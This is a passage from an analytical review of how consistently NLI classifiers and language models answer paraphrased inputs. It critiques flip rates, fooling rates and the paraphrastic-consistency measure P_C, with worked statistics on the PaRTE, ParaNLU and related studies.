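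None of this casts doubt on the model's inconsistency, which is directly observed in the 90 of 1,126 answers that changed. McNemar's test only addresses whether the changes make the model worse overall, and a model can be unreliable without getting worse. The 38 answers that became correct don't help a user whose phrasing leads to one of the 52 that became wrong.

RoBERTa was almost four times as likely to change a wrong answer (20.88%) as a right one (5.5%), which suggests that flips happen mostly on pairs where the model had low confidence, so that a small change in wording is enough to change its answer. But Verma and colleagues did not analyse the models' confidence and left this for later work.

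Even a poor model can be fairly stable. The bag-of-words model is barely more accurate than chance on these pairs, yet it gave the same answer to 85% of them after the rewrite. Differences in flip rate between models can also be very small. Verma and colleagues note that GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but flipped more often, and conclude that better performance may not bring better robustness. They may be right, but GPT-3 flipped only seven more times than BERT (114 against 107).

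RoBERTa changed its answer on about 12.3% of the pairs in which both sentences were rewritten (only 15 of 122), compared with 7.5% of those in which one was. If each rewritten sentence independently had a 7.5% chance of changing the answer, the rate for pairs with two would be 14%, so the increase can be explained without supposing that rewriting both sentences creates a special difficulty.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer language models, though in question answering and mathematics rather than NLI. They put the same questions in several wordings to 13 models, the latest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Average accuracy across wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, but a model's answer to the original question often differed in kind from its most common answer across wordings.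 For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, this happened on 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, although its majority-vote accuracy did not change.

Faghih and colleagues attribute the stable scores to errors that cancel out. This is only part of the explanation, because they graded the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch between the last two is inconsistent but doesn't change accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch of 22% but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly in either condition, so at least 20 of those 22 points must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. NLI with three labels has the same complication, since a model can move from one wrong label to the other.

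### Letting the tested model approve its own rewrites

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on MultiNLI: RoBERTa-large, BART-large, DistilBART (a compressed BART), and three sizes of DeBERTa. For every pair that a classifier labelled correctly, they had the language model Flan-T5-XL rephrase the hypothesis without changing its meaning. They then gave the original hypothesis and the rewrite to the classifier in both orders, and kept the rewrite if the classifier answered "entailment" both times. They repeated this until they had five rewrites per hypothesis, paired each one with the original premise, and recorded whether the classifier's label changed.

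Their main measure is the fooling rate, the share of correctly answered seed pairs for which at least one of the five rewrites changes the model's predicted label. The rate averaged 12.92% on MultiNLI and 16.54% on SNLI across the six models.

The filter is circular, because the classifier that selects the paraphrases may misjudge them. But if the same model is also the one being tested, the filter's labels can reveal contradictions without a person having to decide what a paraphrase means. Suppose the model labels H and H′ as entailing each other, the premise P as entailing H, and the pair P and H′ as neutral. Under a strict reading of entailment, these four labels cannot all be right, because equivalent hypotheses must have the same relation to any premise.

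Because the original answer was correct, the contradiction means that either the new label or the judgement that the two hypotheses are equivalent is wrong, but it doesn't show which. A model that follows the lexical-overlap rule, as BERT did on HANS, would accept "The man helped the woman" as a paraphrase of "The woman helped the man". If it then gave the two sentences different labels, both labels might well be right, but the test would count the difference as a failure.

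The contradiction may also be only apparent if the pair is near the border between two labels, where a slight difference in meaning can change the correct label. The confidence scores partly fit this explanation. Arakelyan and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the three label probabilities, which is 0.47 when a model gives one label all the probability and zero when it gives all three the same probability. The average was about 0.1 lower for rewrites that changed the predicted label. For comparison, a model that gives its three labels 85%, 10% and 5% has a standard deviation of 0.37. The models were therefore less confident when their predictions changed, but on average they were not close to undecided.

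Two annotators looked at 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and rewritten hypotheses and judged 99% to be equivalent. This is good evidence about the rewrites as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the ones that change the label, which matter most here. Most rewrites do not change the label, so a random sample of 100 contains only a few that do, and bad rewrites are likely to be concentrated among those few. Sampling from the rewrites that changed a label would have been more informative. Iyyer and colleagues did this and found many doubtful labels among theirs.

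The circular filter also hides some failures. If a classifier cannot recognise that "The ball is being chased by a dog" means the same as "A dog is chasing the ball", it will reject the passive, and the test will never show how it handles that passive when paired with a premise. The rewrites that are hardest for a model are therefore the most likely to be missing. Those that remain are very close to the originals. On SNLI, the original hypotheses averaged 10.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rewrites 11.2, of which 10.4 matched the original. PaRTE's overlap filter would have removed many of these rewrites, so the two studies test nearly opposite ends of the range of paraphrase.

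As a further consequence, each classifier faces its own set of rewrites. DistilBART's fooling rate on MultiNLI was 16.8%, compared with 12.4% for the full BART model, and Arakelyan and colleagues infer that compression loses knowledge about how sentence meanings are composed. That may be true, but a weaker classifier may also accept looser rewrites, which would make its test harder. The same doubt applies to their finding that larger versions of DeBERTa were hardly more stable than smaller ones. Testing all six models on a common set of rewrites would settle this, but it would no longer guarantee that every failure is a self-contradiction.

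### Five chances to fail

A fooling rate of 12.92% sounds worse than RoBERTa's flip rate of 7.99% on PaRTE, but it comes from giving each model five chances to fail instead of one. If each rewrite has the same independent chance q of changing the label, the fooling rate for k rewrites is

F = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 2.7% and k = 5, F is about 13%, so a model that changes its label on fewer than 3% of rewrites could produce the MultiNLI figure. For SNLI, the matching value of q is about 3.6%.

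However, the flips are unlikely to be independent. A pair that the model classifies with low confidence will probably flip for several rewrites, while a clear pair may flip for none. If exactly one of the five rewrites changed the label for every fooled pair, the average flip rate per rewrite would be 12.92% / 5, or 2.6%. If all five did, it would be 12.92%. The published fooling rate is compatible with any flip rate between these limits. A model at the lower limit gets an occasional rewrite wrong, whereas one at the upper limit fails consistently on a small group of pairs.

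Reporting both numbers would be easy. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about medical images, defines both. In its example, one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, which counts as 100% for that question on the first measure and 25% on the second.

The abstract of *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* calls the 12.92% a degradation in performance, which is misleading for another reason. Arakelyan and colleagues included only pairs that the model had originally labelled correctly, so a rewrite could never correct a wrong answer. On PaRTE, paraphrasing changed 52 of RoBERTa's answers from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. A test limited to pairs the model had first labelled correctly would have counted only the 52.

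Results on ANLI, the dataset of pairs that people wrote to defeat earlier models, are even harder to interpret. Average fooling rates were between 41% and 49%, but the models were trained only on MultiNLI and were at or near chance on much of ANLI. RoBERTa-large labelled 26.75% of the third round's pairs correctly, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky, and there is no reason to expect lucky answers to stay correct across five rewrites.

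### What the strict rate measures

Arakelyan and colleagues also report a "strict" fooling rate, meant to capture changes from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. It was 6.58% on MultiNLI, about half the ordinary rate. They conclude that more than half of the label changes go to the opposite label, but their breakdown by label does not support this.

| Correct label | MultiNLI: any change (%) | MultiNLI: strict (%) | SNLI: any change (%) | SNLI: strict (%) |
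|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13.41 | 2.78 | 18.73 | 9.54 |
| Neutral | 14.33 | 14.33 | 19.42 | 19.42 |
| Contradiction | 11.17 | 3.69 | 11.82 | 2.92 |
| All | 12.92 | 6.58 | 16.54 | 10.24 |

"Neutral" has no opposite, so the strict rate counts every change from neutral as drastic. If the three labels are about equally common among the correctly answered pairs, neutral pairs account for roughly 70% of the strict rate on MultiNLI. Of the entailed pairs whose label changed on any rewrite, only about a fifth had a rewrite that the model labelled contradiction, while about a third of the contradiction pairs that changed had one labelled entailment. Most of the instability on MultiNLI is therefore between neighbouring labels, which again suggests borderline cases more than a general failure to understand.

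On SNLI, by contrast, about half of the fooled entailment pairs had a rewrite that the model labelled contradiction. Those pairs are worth reading to see whether the rewrites or the models are at fault.

### Using a different model as the checker

The two-way entailment filter is sound in principle. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) calls the relation mutual implication and uses it to define paraphrase. The weak point is the classifier that applies the definition. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) compares classifiers trained on MultiNLI with GPT-4 at detecting paraphrases, using 400 human-annotated items. The classifier approach was right 85% of the time and GPT-4 98%. A 15% error rate would be a serious problem in a test where models change their answers on 3% to 8% of the rewrites.

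Some rejections that look like errors are correct for NLI. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) applies a two-way entailment score to 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question, one short and one long. In a typical pair, the short answer to who wrote *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin." and the long one is a full sentence that adds the year of publication. The average score was 0.291 out of 1. This is too strict for checking facts, but it is what a researcher wants when rewriting a hypothesis, because a premise that names the author may not give the year, and the longer version would then be neutral instead of entailed.

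The obvious way to avoid this circularity is to write and check the paraphrases with different models, neither of which is the model being tested. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether they keep the original meaning. A BART model trained on MultiNLI must also give entailment a score above 0.75 in both directions. That last check is harmless in a test of question answering, but in a test of NLI classifiers it would bring back some of the circularity, because classifiers trained on the same data probably make some of the same mistakes.

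Faghih and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the checker matters. In their main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, one of the models they tested, both wrote the rewrites and judged them, with the same BART filter as a second step. Five annotators checked about 1,250 question pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only rewrites that GPT-5 had also approved, and they report that this stricter filter did not change their conclusions.

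This holds for the weaker models. The mismatch between the original answer and the majority answer went from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B and stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. For the stronger models, the relative change was large, with GPT-4.1 falling from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.3%. These percentages represent few questions, and the stricter filter also left slightly fewer rewrites for each. The pattern is still plausible, because a bad rewrite can change a strong model's answer as easily as a weak one's, but the strong model makes few other errors, so bad rewrites account for a larger share of its errors. Loose checking may therefore matter most for the best models, which are the ones people now want to test.

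### Ungrammatical rewrites that reveal the label

Verma and colleagues asked their crowd workers about grammar because of a problem in an older dataset, FN+. It contains about 150,000 NLI pairs derived from FrameNet, a database of word meanings with example sentences. Its makers took an example sentence as the premise and replaced a word to produce the hypothesis. They labelled the pair "entailed" if crowd workers had approved the replacement as a paraphrase and "not entailed" if the workers had rejected it. For example, "That is the way the system works" entails "That is the way the framework works." But one of the not-entailed hypotheses, "That is the way the system creations," is ungrammatical.

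A reader can see that something is wrong with that last sentence without the premise. Poliak and colleagues found that their hypothesis-only model scored 62.4% on FN+'s development set, where always answering "not entailed" scores 56.8%. The model was right on 76.3% of the not-entailed pairs and 44.2% of the entailed ones. They present the 76.3% as a 34% improvement over the baseline, but the 56.8% they compare it with is the share of pairs labelled "not entailed", not an accuracy on those pairs. A fairer comparison is with a program that guesses at random but answers "not entailed" as often as the model did, about 67% of the time. The model beat that program by about 9 points on the not-entailed pairs and 12 points on the entailed ones, so it had found a real cue.

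To find out what the cue was, Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses, 50 for each combination of correct label and model answer.

| Correct label | Model's answer | Grammatical hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | entailed | 88% |
| Entailed | not entailed | 68% |
| Not entailed | entailed | 38% |
| Not entailed | not entailed | 20% |

Weighting these figures by how often each combination occurs gives a rough estimate that 77% of the entailed hypotheses in the whole set are grammatical, but only 24% of the others. A program that answered "entailed" for every grammatical hypothesis and "not entailed" for the rest would score about 76%. The best result that Poliak and colleagues list for a model with access to both sentences is 80.5%. With samples of 50 the estimate could be off by several points, but it implies that most of a model's apparent skill at recognising paraphrase on FN+ could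 come from detecting ungrammatical hypotheses.

In *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trace the bad grammar in the same dataset to replacements that belong to a different part of speech, such as the noun "creations" for the verb "works". They trained classifiers on sentence representations from four translation systems. Three of the classifiers scored between 0.8 and 6.5 points higher on pairs where the part of speech had changed, and the fourth scored 4.2 points lower. All four scored below the majority baseline on FN+ as a whole, so this is weak evidence that models use the cue, although the faulty replacements are easy to see.

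A test made of label-preserving rewrites is less prone to this leak, because each rewrite's label comes from the seed pair and doesn't depend on the quality of the paraphrase. The leak can still arise if the rewriting model garbles some kinds of sentence more than others. If it has trouble with "nobody" and "no", for example, ungrammatical hypotheses will be more common among contradictions. Counting grammatical errors separately for each label would reveal this. A hypothesis-only classifier would also reveal it, if it did better when trained on the rewrites than when trained on the original hypotheses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this kind of classifier to expose such cues.

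Bad grammar distorts a test even when it is spread evenly over the labels. PaRTE's paraphrasing model made grammatical errors in just under 8% of the sentences that Verma and colleagues sampled before the crowd check. One output was "British servicemen detained by British servicemen detained." If a model changes its answer after a rewrite like that, it may be only because the sentence makes no sense.

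## Scoring many wordings of the same problem

A flip rate compares each rewrite with one original, and a fooling rate grows with the number of rewrites. Both are awkward when a problem has eight or nine wordings and any of them could have been the original. For such problems, Srikanth and colleagues propose *paraphrastic consistency*, or P_C, the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. They use it to estimate how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording and how much from differences between problems.

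### Deriving the measure

Let θ be the model's accuracy on the wordings of one problem, so a model that answers three of five wordings correctly has θ = 0.6. Now pick two wordings of this problem at random, each independently of the other. The model gets both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over all problems, which is what E stands for, gives

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²].

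Otherwise the model gets one wording right and the other wrong, which has probability 2θ(1 − θ). The same quantity can therefore be written as

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

This second form connects P_C with variance. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among the wordings of a single problem, the variance of R is θ(1 − θ), which is zero if the model gets them all right or all wrong and largest if it gets half of them right. The law of total variance divides the variance over the whole test into two parts:

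Var(R) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first part comes from different wordings of the same problem. The second comes from differences between problems, for instance because some are harder. If the overall accuracy is A, the total variance is A(1 − A), so the share due to wording is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / (A(1 − A)) = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

The table works this out for a model that faces two problems with five wordings each.

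| | Correct answers | θ | θ² + (1 − θ)² | θ(1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Problem 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

P_C is 0.76. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which wording accounts for 0.12, or 75%. A different model might get every wording of four problems right and every wording of a fifth wrong. Its accuracy would also be 0.8, but its P_C would be 1, and wording would account for none of the variance. A test with one wording per problem cannot distinguish these two models.

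In a task with two labels, a model scores the same on two wordings exactly when it gives them the same label. A wrong official label therefore doesn't affect P_C, as long as all the wordings share one correct label. This is an advantage on data where people often disagree about the label. The advantage disappears with the three labels of ordinary NLI, because P_C counts a switch between two wrong labels as consistent. A researcher who applies P_C to SNLI should also report how often the predicted labels match across wordings.

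### The floor that accuracy sets

P_C cannot take just any value at a given accuracy. It is lowest when every problem has the same θ, because all the variance then comes from wording. The minimum is

1 − 2A(1 − A),

which is 0.68 for the model in the example. The floor is 0.50 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.82 at 90% and 0.98 at 99%. A very accurate model will therefore have a high P_C even if wording causes all of its errors, and a P_C of 0.85 would be mediocre for one model and impossible for another. It makes sense to compare P_C with its floor, or to report the share of variance as well.

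A third figure, calculated from the same quantities, may be easier to interpret. If a model answers one wording wrongly, the probability that it would answer another wording of the same problem correctly is E[θ(1 − θ)] / (1 − A). In the example this is 0.12 / 0.2, or 60%.

### Small sets look too consistent

The formula for P_C is exact if θ is the model's accuracy over all possible wordings of a problem. In practice, θ is estimated from a handful of wordings, and the formula then includes pairs in which a wording is compared with itself. These pairs always agree, which inflates P_C.

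The five wordings of the second problem make ten distinct pairs. The model gets both wordings right in three of these pairs and both wrong in one, so it is consistent on 0.40 of them, not 0.52. Over both problems, P_C falls from 0.76 to 0.70. A researcher with n wordings per problem can correct the bias by multiplying the inconsistency, 1 − P_C, by n/(n − 1). The uncorrected inconsistency is 20% too low with five wordings and 50% too low with two.

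This matters for syntactic tests because many sentences allow only two or three clean rewrites. It also makes uncorrected P_C values incomparable between sets of different sizes. With two wordings and two labels, the corrected P_C is one minus the flip rate, so RoBERTa's flip rate of 7.99% on PaRTE corresponds to a P_C of about 92%.

Other scores depend on the number of wordings in ways that are harder to correct. Faghih and colleagues report the share of problems that a model solves in at least one wording, the share it solves in every wording, and the gap between them. For the model in the example, these shares are 100% and 50%. Adding wordings can only raise the first share and lower the second, so the gap tends to widen even if the model is no less stable. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings of each question, averages it over the questions, and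 reports the negative base-2 logarithm. This score rises by one point each time the average spread halves, and it is infinite for a model with no spread.

### When the same wording gets different answers

The calculation so far attributes all variation within a problem to wording. That is reasonable for a classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model that samples its answers may give different answers to the same wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to separate differences between questions from variation among a model's repeated answers to one question.

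Both effects can be present at once, so *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides the variance among what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and residual noise. Estimating all three requires several answers to each wording.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied the two-part split to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on standard benchmarks. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they treat these shares as upper bounds. The changes also included typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks, so the shares are a poor guide to the effect of paraphrase alone.

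### The ParaNLU problems

To estimate P_C, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a set of 1,000 problems with 7,782 human-written paraphrases. The problems come equally from four datasets, none of which uses the ordinary three-label task. The 250 problems that build on SNLI have 1,980 of the paraphrases.

Three quarters of the problems involve *defeasible inference*, in which new information can strengthen or weaken a conclusion. They come from datasets that Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. For the SNLI part, they took about 10,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, nearly all neutral, and asked crowd workers to write updates, which are sentences that make the hypothesis more or less likely. One premise describes two men and a dog standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. The update "The men are facing their granary"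 strengthens the hypothesis, while "The men are studying a tour map" weakens it. The model has to classify each update as a strengthener or a weakener. The other defeasible problems concern everyday events (from the ATOMIC dataset) and social norms (from SOCIAL-CHEM-101), and the norm problems have no premise.

The remaining problems involve *abductive inference*, or finding the best explanation. In the format of *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), a model reads two observations, one later than the other, and chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses about what happened. For example, George decides to buy a TV, and later it turns out just as he'd hoped. The model should choose the hypothesis that he put the TV where he wanted it, rather than the one that its screen was cracked.

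Srikanth and colleagues had three workers each produce three rewrites of every update or hypothesis. The workers saw the whole problem and, to encourage variety, a running measure of how many words their rewrite shared with the original. One of the researchers then checked every rewrite in context and removed the unacceptable ones, which left between seven and nine per problem on average. On a sample of 100, four people agreed well about which rewrites were acceptable, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

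The rewrites have to preserve the label, but their meaning can change somewhat. In one problem, a man is standing in front of a cashier, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the update is "The man got a discount." An acceptable rewrite is "The man saved 10% with a coupon." The original update doesn't mention a coupon or a percentage, but both sentences make the smile more likely for much the same reason.

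### How consistent the models were

Srikanth and colleagues chose the problems to cover RoBERTa's whole range of confidence in the correct label, rather than at random, so RoBERTa was wrong on about half of the originals by design. On the SNLI part, its accuracy on the paraphrases was 53.8% and its P_C was 74.8%. The researchers then weighted the problems to match the spread of confidence on the ordinary test set, which raised accuracy to 84.6% and P_C to 90.1%.

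The table gives RoBERTa's weighted results in percent for all four datasets. The first two columns are published figures, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| Source of the problems | Accuracy | P_C | Floor for P_C | Variance due to wording | Chance that another wording corrects an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 38 | 32 |
| ATOMIC | 77.9 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 37 | 29 |
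| SOCIAL-CHEM-101 | 87.8 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 38 | 33 |
| Abductive inference | 81.5 | 86.3 | 69.8 | 45 | 37 |

When RoBERTa gets one of these problems wrong, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting another wording right. Correcting for the size of the sets would raise the values in the last two columns by about a seventh.

If RoBERTa answers one wording of an SNLI problem correctly, the chance that it gets another wrong is about 6%, much lower than the chance that it gets another right after a wrong answer. We can learn little about the model from this asymmetry. Between two randomly chosen wordings, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are equally frequent, but the changes from wrong to right are a larger share of the wrong answers because there are far fewer wrong answers than right ones.

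Gaps of two or three points in P_C are weak evidence of a real difference, because the weighted results may depend heavily on a few dozen problems. If the 250 SNLI problems are spread evenly over ten confidence bands, each band has about 25. RoBERTa is right on 87% of the ordinary test set and probably has high confidence in most of those answers, so most of the weight may fall on only a few bands.

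The next table compares models on the SNLI part, again in percent and after weighting.

| Model | Accuracy | P_C | Floor for P_C | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 38 |
| LSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 54 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 38 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 51 |
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 51.3 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 24 |

GPT-3 Curie, a small and now very old model given 36 examples in its prompt, has the lowest share of variance due to wording. Srikanth and colleagues call its P_C competitive with RoBERTa's. But its accuracy is close to chance, and the simplest way for a model to be consistent with such low accuracy is to give nearly every problem the same answer.

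On abductive inference, the bag-of-words model and the LSTM were perfectly consistent, with a P_C of 100%, but their accuracies were 52.4% and 51.6%. Each most likely chose the first hypothesis every time or the second every time. Rewording the hypotheses doesn't change their order, so such a model is right on every wording of about half the problems and wrong on every wording of the rest.

RoBERTa's lead over DeBERTa in the table is doubtful. DeBERTa is more accurate on the full SNLI-based test set, at 91.2% against RoBERTa's 86.7%. Srikanth and colleagues selected the problems by RoBERTa's confidence, and the weighting may correct for that selection better for RoBERTa than for other models.

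### Pretraining and fine-tuning

To see how pretraining affects consistency, Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text, from 1 million tokens to about 30 billion. Accuracy and P_C both rose with each increase in pretraining. Up to 100 million tokens, P_C rose faster than accuracy alone would explain, so the share of variance due to wording fell. Beyond that, the share stayed about the same, and P_C rose only about as much as the gains in accuracy would explain. The effect of the first increase is harder to interpret because the model with the least pretraining also had only about a third as many parameters as the others.

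They then fine-tuned fully pretrained RoBERTa-large models on between 1% and 100% of the training examples for each defeasible dataset. P_C fell as the amount of data grew. It started high because models trained on 5% of the data or less gave every problem the same answer, which was right about half the time. Any model that learns to tell strengthening updates from weakening ones has to lose that kind of consistency. The fall is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning makes models more fragile, but it does show that fine-tuning on single wordings doesn't teach a model to treat paraphrases alike.

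### Human and automatic paraphrases

Most tests of paraphrase use rewrites generated by a model, which may be easier to handle than human ones. Srikanth and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing the same problems with GPT-3 and with a system trained for paraphrasing. One of the researchers again validated the results, leaving 7,295 paraphrases.

RoBERTa had a higher P_C on the automatic paraphrases than on the human ones in all four datasets except the one about social norms. The automatic paraphrases were closer to the originals on every measure in the table. Distances range from 0 to 100, with larger numbers meaning greater change, while larger similarity numbers mean less change in meaning.

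| Source of the problems | Change in words (automatic / human) | Change in syntax (automatic / human) | Similarity of meaning (automatic / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24.1 / 34.4 | 18.5 / 24.6 | 76.3 / 67.4 |
| ATOMIC | 30.4 / 36.9 | 19.2 / 22.4 | 66.7 / 58.7 |
| SOCIAL-CHEM-101 | 30.8 / 40.0 | 22.2 / 24.5 | 70.1 / 60.1 |
| Abductive inference | 25.0 / 35.3 | 20.3 / 26.8 | 74.3 / 64.0 |

Because all three measures increase together, the comparison cannot show which of them makes the human paraphrases harder. In the exception, social norms, people changed the words and the meaning more than the models did, by about the same margin as in the other datasets, but they changed the syntax by only 2.3 points more, the smallest difference of the four. This would fit with syntax mattering most, but it is only one dataset, and Srikanth and colleagues suggest instead that writers have less context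 to use without a premise. Their syntax measure also covers only the upper levels of the parse tree, so it could easily miss a change of possessive or a particle shift.

The human writers received the whole problem, but the models received only the sentence to be rewritten. A model given the context might have produced bolder paraphrases.

Paraphrases written by language models seem mild in newer tests as well. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase benchmark questions in three ways. Even the most damaging way lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the most damaging word-level change (a category that includes typos) lowered it by 6.5. The pattern is not universal, since GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may make questions easier by standardising their language. A small drop in accuracy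 can also hide many changes in individual predictions, as it did on PaRTE.

### Whether shortcuts explain the inconsistency

If a model relies on a giveaway word, rewording the sentence could remove that word and change the model's answer. That change would have more to do with the dataset than with paraphrase. These data do contain giveaways. Rudinger and colleagues trained a model on the update alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and it labelled 65.1% of the SNLI-based test problems correctly, compared with 50.3% for always choosing the more common label. With the full problem, it scored 81.6%, close to the human figure of 83.6%.

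Srikanth and colleagues split the defeasible problems into two groups by whether an update-only model of this kind labelled the original update correctly. A correct label suggests that the update contains a shortcut. For each group, they then measured the P_C of the ordinary RoBERTa model, which is given the full problem.

| Source of the problems | P_C where the update-only model was right (%) | P_C where it was wrong (%) |
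|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| ATOMIC | 87.4 | 86.5 |
| SOCIAL-CHEM-101 | 90.9 | 93.5 |

RoBERTa is not much more consistent in the second group, and on SNLI it is less consistent. If lost shortcuts caused the inconsistency, it should be much more consistent there, so Srikanth and colleagues conclude that something other than shortcuts must be involved.

The conclusion is plausible, but the second group is not free of cues. On a problem with no cue, the update-only model should be right about half the time. On the paraphrases in SNLI's second group it was right only 20.7% of the time, before any weighting, so many of these updates must contain words that point to the wrong answer. The misleading cue and the correct inference might then pull RoBERTa's predictions in opposite directions, with the wording determining which has more effect, and this could explain the lower P_C on SNLI.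 Problems on which the update-only model favours neither answer would make a better comparison.

The same figures also cast doubt on the conclusion that most shortcuts do not survive paraphrasing. In SNLI's first group, the update-only model's accuracy fell from 100% on the originals to 81.8% on the paraphrases. So in both groups it kept its original answer about four times out of five, which suggests that most of the shortcuts did survive.

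The low weighted accuracy that Srikanth and colleagues point to in the first group, 54.6%, is probably a side effect of the weighting. That group contains no problems on which the update-only model had low confidence in the correct label, and if the calculation counts those missing problems as errors, the result is far too low. The weighted accuracies of the two groups, 54.6% and 6.9%, add up to 61.5%, which is close to the 65.1% that Rudinger and colleagues found for the whole test set. One would expect this if each figure were the group's contribution to the total rather than the accuracy within the group.

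### Whether loose paraphrases change the problem

P_C counts all variation within a set as an effect of wording, but a label-preserving rewrite may also change the problem. To connect "saved 10% with a coupon" with a smile, a model has to know that coupons reduce prices and that people like lower prices. "Got a discount" requires only the second fact. A model could understand the coupon sentence and still fail because it lacks a fact about shopping, and P_C would count this failure as an effect of wording.

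Srikanth and colleagues recognise that some of their human paraphrases involve reasoning between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world, and they explicitly assume that the two can be separated. To the extent that they can't, the 38% for SNLI overstates the effect of phrasing. Using small sets biases the figure downward, so the net error is unknown.

Rewriting a problem can change the strength of the evidence as well as the knowledge required. When Rudinger and colleagues had other workers rate the original SNLI updates, the raters recognised 77.2% of the weakening updates as weakening. They judged 8.9% to be strengthening and did not agree on 12.9%, so a fair number of problems are near the border between the two labels. The validators of ParaNLU checked whether each rewrite was acceptable, not how strongly it supported the hypothesis. Rating the rewrites on Rudinger and colleagues'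 five-point scale, from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", would show which of them had kept their strength. P_C could then be calculated for those alone.

One good reply to the objection is that its force depends on what P_C is for. Srikanth and colleagues ask whether a model would have received the same credit if the writer of a test question had worded it differently, and the writer could just as well have mentioned a coupon. The looser set of alternatives is the right one for judging how far to trust a benchmark score. It is a weaker basis for claims about a model's grasp of language, and weaker still for claims about syntax.

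Models are also unstable under much stricter paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if it asked for exactly the same information as the original, and they always took each model's most likely output, which removes sampling noise. In the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets still contained at least two different outcomes. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 40% on SimpleQA and 31% on TruthfulQA. These are not NLI tasks, and a single deviating answer is enough for a set to count, so the percentages cannot be compared with 1 − P_C. But they make it unlikely that loose rewriting fully explains ParaNLU's results.

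The formula does not require loose paraphrases. A set could consist of one caption and its possessive, particle and relative-clause rewrites, all with the same content words. Variance within such a set would be much harder to attribute to a change in the problem, but the correction for small sets would be essential with only four wordings.

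## Controls that isolate the effect of syntax

A rewrite that keeps every content word still changes more than the syntactic construction. Turning "A dog is chasing the ball" into "The ball is being chased by a dog" adds two words, replaces "chasing" with "chased", and produces a sentence that few people would write as a caption. If a model's answer changes, any of these side effects could be the cause. To test whether syntax is the cause, a researcher has to compare the rewrite with others that share some of these side effects but keep the original construction.

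### What else a rewrite changes

The most important side effect of rewriting is probably that it changes the overlap between premise and hypothesis. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, |h ∩ p| / |h|. Each pair below has an overlap of 1.00 before rewriting. The last three columns give the overlap afterwards, counting distinct words and treating "'s" as a word.

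| Construction | Premise → hypothesis | Only hypothesis rewritten | Only premise rewritten | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A dog is chasing the red ball. → A dog is chasing the ball. | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Possessive | The woman's brown dog is asleep. → The woman's dog is asleep. | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Relative clause | A man wearing a red hat is asleep. → A man wearing a hat is asleep. | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
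| Particle shift | A man holds up a red cup. → A man holds up a cup. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

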